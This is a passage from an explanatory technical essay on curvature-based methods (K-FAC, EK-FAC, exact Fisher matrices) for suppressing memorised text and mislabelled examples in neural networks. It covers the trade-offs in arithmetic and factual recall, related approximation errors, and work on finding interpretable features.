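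K-FAC's advantage over truncating singular values is much less certain. The two methods differed by about seven of the 512 quotations, and truncating singular values gave slightly better results on the other two measures. K-FAC had a clearer lead in the 1-billion-parameter model, where 27.7% of quotations remained after its edit, compared with 39.6% after truncating singular values, but BSN had the lowest perplexity of the three methods there. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the weights' leading singular vectors may align with the leading eigenvectors of A, as Staats and colleagues found in Pythia's MLPs, but did not test this.

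The vision transformer gives stronger evidence for using curvature, because each mislabelled image has a true label that an edit can restore. Editing the first and last layers with K-FAC reduced the share of memorised wrong labels from 81.6% to 3.5%, and truncating singular values did the same. But K-FAC restored the true label for 66.5% of these images, compared with 58.9% for truncation. It also raised validation accuracy from 67.0% to 71.7%, compared with 67.8% for truncation and 77.2% for a model trained without wrong labels.

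Some of the memorised text remains in the edited language model. Changing the position of the prompt raised the average length of exact recitation from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens, compared with a rise from 4.6 to 9.8 for BSN. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have erased the memorised text, and they expect that further training could bring some of it back.

### The cost to arithmetic and factual recall

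The edit affected some abilities much more than others, as these accuracies for OLMo-2 7B show:

| Task | No edit | K-FAC | BSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| Science questions with the key fact supplied | 88.8% | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| Trivia with an article supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| Other facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
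| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |

On one GSM8K problem, the edited model reproduced the original model's reasoning word for word, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. The edit mostly preserved performance on reasoning tasks, but accuracy at following navigation instructions fell from 70.8% to 62.4%.

Merullo and colleagues place these abilities on a spectrum from memorisation to reasoning. They acknowledge that the model may have memorised arithmetic problems, or may calculate with precise directions that few other tasks use. Averaging would easily give such specialised directions low curvature. If a skill's direction has a curvature of 100 on the 1% of tokens that need it and 0 elsewhere, its average curvature is 1, the same as for a memorised item in the earlier example. Low average curvature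 therefore shows that the sample depends on a direction rarely or weakly, but not whether the direction is used for memorisation or calculation.

Two results fit this broader reading. Accuracy fell most on rare types of fact, dropping by 78% for company chief executives but hardly changing for countries' largest cities. The ranking by rarity was only approximate, because it came from an earlier OLMo model. BSN also suppressed almost all the training passages with much less damage to arithmetic and factual recall, so suppressing recitation doesn't have to remove these abilities.

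One could test directly whether arithmetic ranked low only because it was rare by adding more of it to the text used to compute A and G. If rarity was the only reason, the arithmetic directions should move up the spectrum, and the edit should then preserve arithmetic while still suppressing recitation.

### A follow-up with exact curvature

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) found in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* that the choice of data changes the result. They trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and computed each layer's Fisher matrix exactly instead of using K-FAC. They then kept only the part of each layer's weights in the span of the top eigenvectors.

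One experiment used ordinary images plus 500 images of random noise with random labels. In the first layer, about 45 eigenvectors were enough for nearly full accuracy on the ordinary images, while accuracy on the noise images stayed at about 30%. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together, so no cut-off could separate them.

Another experiment used a training set in which 10% of the images had wrong labels. When the method was applied to all layers together, the top eigenvectors favoured the true labels only if the Fisher matrix was computed from correctly labelled images. Including the mislabelled images removed this separation, although it was still visible in the first layer. An analyst may therefore have to know which examples are mislabelled before using curvature to suppress them.

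They also measured how much each image contributed to each eigenvalue. The noise images contributed mainly to the smallest eigenvalues, as the averaging account predicts. But mislabelled images contributed in a constant proportion across the whole spectrum, probably because the network processes a mislabelled photograph of a dog using most of the same features it uses for other photographs of dogs.

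Memorised items also don't always have separate directions. Removing the top nine eigenvectors of a single noise image's Fisher matrix lowered accuracy on the whole set of noise images from 100% to 75.6% but barely affected ordinary images, so the noise images must share some directions. For mislabelled images, the same procedure lowered accuracy on the set only to 99.8%.

Bernstein and colleagues explain part of the trade-off with a linear model fitted to n examples. It has r informative features and d "barcode" features, which are random numbers that help the model identify individual examples but predict nothing about new ones. Deleting the barcode weights after training reduces the expected error by

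σ²d/(n − r − d − 1),

where σ² is the total variance of the label noise. With 1,000 examples and ten informative features, the reduction is 0.11σ² for 100 barcode features and 4.2σ² for 800.

In a real network, we don't know which features are barcodes, so we have to use the spectrum to separate them. If each barcode feature has a variance of 1, an informative feature stands out only if its variance exceeds 1 + √(d/(n − r)). This threshold is 1.32 for 100 barcode features and 1.90 for 800. Covariance matrices have the same kind of threshold. Below it, informative and barcode features mix, and removing the low end of the spectrum deletes some of both.

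Removing the lower eigenvectors can still improve generalisation. Bernstein and colleagues trained a small transformer to infer a linear rule from examples in its input, until it memorised the training rules and got worse at new ones. Keeping only the top eigenvectors of the second block's MLP recovered about half of the lost performance on new rules. The same edit to any other part of the transformer worsened performance on both training and new rules.

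### Massive activations in the activation factor

Massive activations could distort the ranking, because A is a second-moment matrix computed from tokens' full activation vectors. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that the first position triggers massive activations in nearly all the models they tested, whichever token is there. Merullo and colleagues left out the last position of each sequence when they collected A, but kept the first.

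How much this matters depends on normalisation, which *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* describes as critical for regulating the scale of massive activations before the MLP. Suppose every normalised vector has 4,096 coordinates and a squared length of 4,096. If the vectors for one token in every 512 all point in the same direction, they add 4,096/512 = 8 to A's eigenvalue in that direction. The average eigenvalue is about 1, so that direction would rank high but not dominate.

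Without normalisation, values as large as those in LLaMA2-7B would put about 99% of A's total into one direction. An edit that keeps 60% of the curvature would then keep almost nothing except that direction, and would probably destroy the model. The edited OLMo-2 matrices kept their full rank and the model still worked, so an effect this extreme can't have occurred. A smaller effect is still possible. To check for it, one can compute A and G without the first token and see whether the edit keeps the same pairs.

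The first token can also break the independence assumption. Suppose one token in 100 has (vᵀa)² = 100 but no gradient, while the others have (uᵀg)² = 1 but no activation along v. The true curvature along uvᵀ is zero, but K-FAC multiplies the averages 0.99 and 1 and gets 0.99. The EK-FAC variant keeps the same eigenvectors but measures the average of (uᵀg)²(vᵀa)² directly for each pair. *Under the Influence* (2026) explains that this takes one extra pass over the data.

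### Errors within and between layers

In tests on networks of different widths, *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) found that the factorisation within each layer accounted for about 70–78% of the gap between K-FAC and the true Hessian. EK-FAC corrects the eigenvalues, and therefore the ranking of the eigenvectors, but the eigenvectors themselves still become less accurate as networks get deeper.

K-FAC also ignores the links between layers, and so does EK-FAC, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes. *Better Hessians Matter* found that the resulting error was smaller but grew with depth, while *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* found that ignoring the links caused large errors in language models. The links could matter for an edit to three neighbouring layers. In the earlier two-layer example with a link of 0.9, moving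 both weights by 1 from a minimum would raise the loss by 1.9, but K-FAC would predict a rise of only 1.

One can measure this by editing each layer alone, then all three together, and comparing the rises in loss. The edit is also too large for any local approximation to be fully reliable. The claim that the removed pairs are the flat ones depends on K-FAC being accurate, but the recitation results don't, because Merullo and colleagues measured them on the edited model.

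### Adding knowledge in flat directions

Other researchers store new information in low-curvature directions. *CrispEdit* (2026) projects the gradients for an edit onto such directions so that the edit does less damage to the model's other abilities. *CurvDelta* (2026) confines both learning and unlearning to pairs in which both eigenvectors have low eigenvalues in their factors. If every allowed pair has a curvature of at most κ, then under the paper's quadratic approximation a change ΔW in one layer raises the loss by at most ½κ|ΔW|², where |ΔW|² is the sum of the squared entries of ΔW.

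This limit applies to the average loss over the data researchers want to preserve. An average rise of 0.01 could come entirely from the 1% of tokens that involve arithmetic, in which case the loss on those tokens would rise by 1 on average. Merullo and colleagues' results suggest that this is a real danger, so both the data used to compute the curvature and the later tests should include rare skills and facts.

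### Looking for individual features

Merullo and colleagues interpret broad bands of the spectrum. Earlier, in *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tried to use ideas from loss geometry to find individual features, but had little success with language models. They started from the idea that many directions in a network don't affect its output, and that removing them should make the rest easier to understand.

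The method works backwards from the last layer. At each layer, it drops the principal components of the activations that have almost no variance and rescales the rest to equal variance. It then computes how strongly the next layer's features respond to each direction, and takes the leading singular vectors of these responses as the new features. For example, a direction with a standard deviation of 10 but no effect on the next layer can come first in PCA, but this method drops it.

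This worked fairly well in small networks. In the middle layer of transformers trained on modular addition, PCA gave about 14 apparently irrelevant features across five training runs, while the new method gave three. In a small CIFAR-10 classifier, the method found one direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles, whereas PCA spread the distinction over several directions. Moving each image to the correct side of that direction raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. This confirms that the network uses the direction, but the size of the gain is hard to interpret because the correction used the true labels.

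In GPT-2, a token's position explained about 97% of the variance in the first four directions. The first marked the start of the text, where GPT-2's massive activations occur. PCA gave almost the same result. Most of the other directions that Bushnaq and colleagues examined had no clear meaning. One responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but this did not explain its moderate responses. They could remove 80–95% of the connections between features with only a limited rise in loss, but they could do the same with principal components.

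Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that their method failed because it can find at most as many features as a layer has coordinates, while language models may represent many more. The number of eigenvectors of A has the same limit, so individual K-FAC eigenvectors may be just as hard to label. The memorisation edit avoids this problem because it removes millions of eigenvector pairs at once, without requiring each pair to be interpretable.
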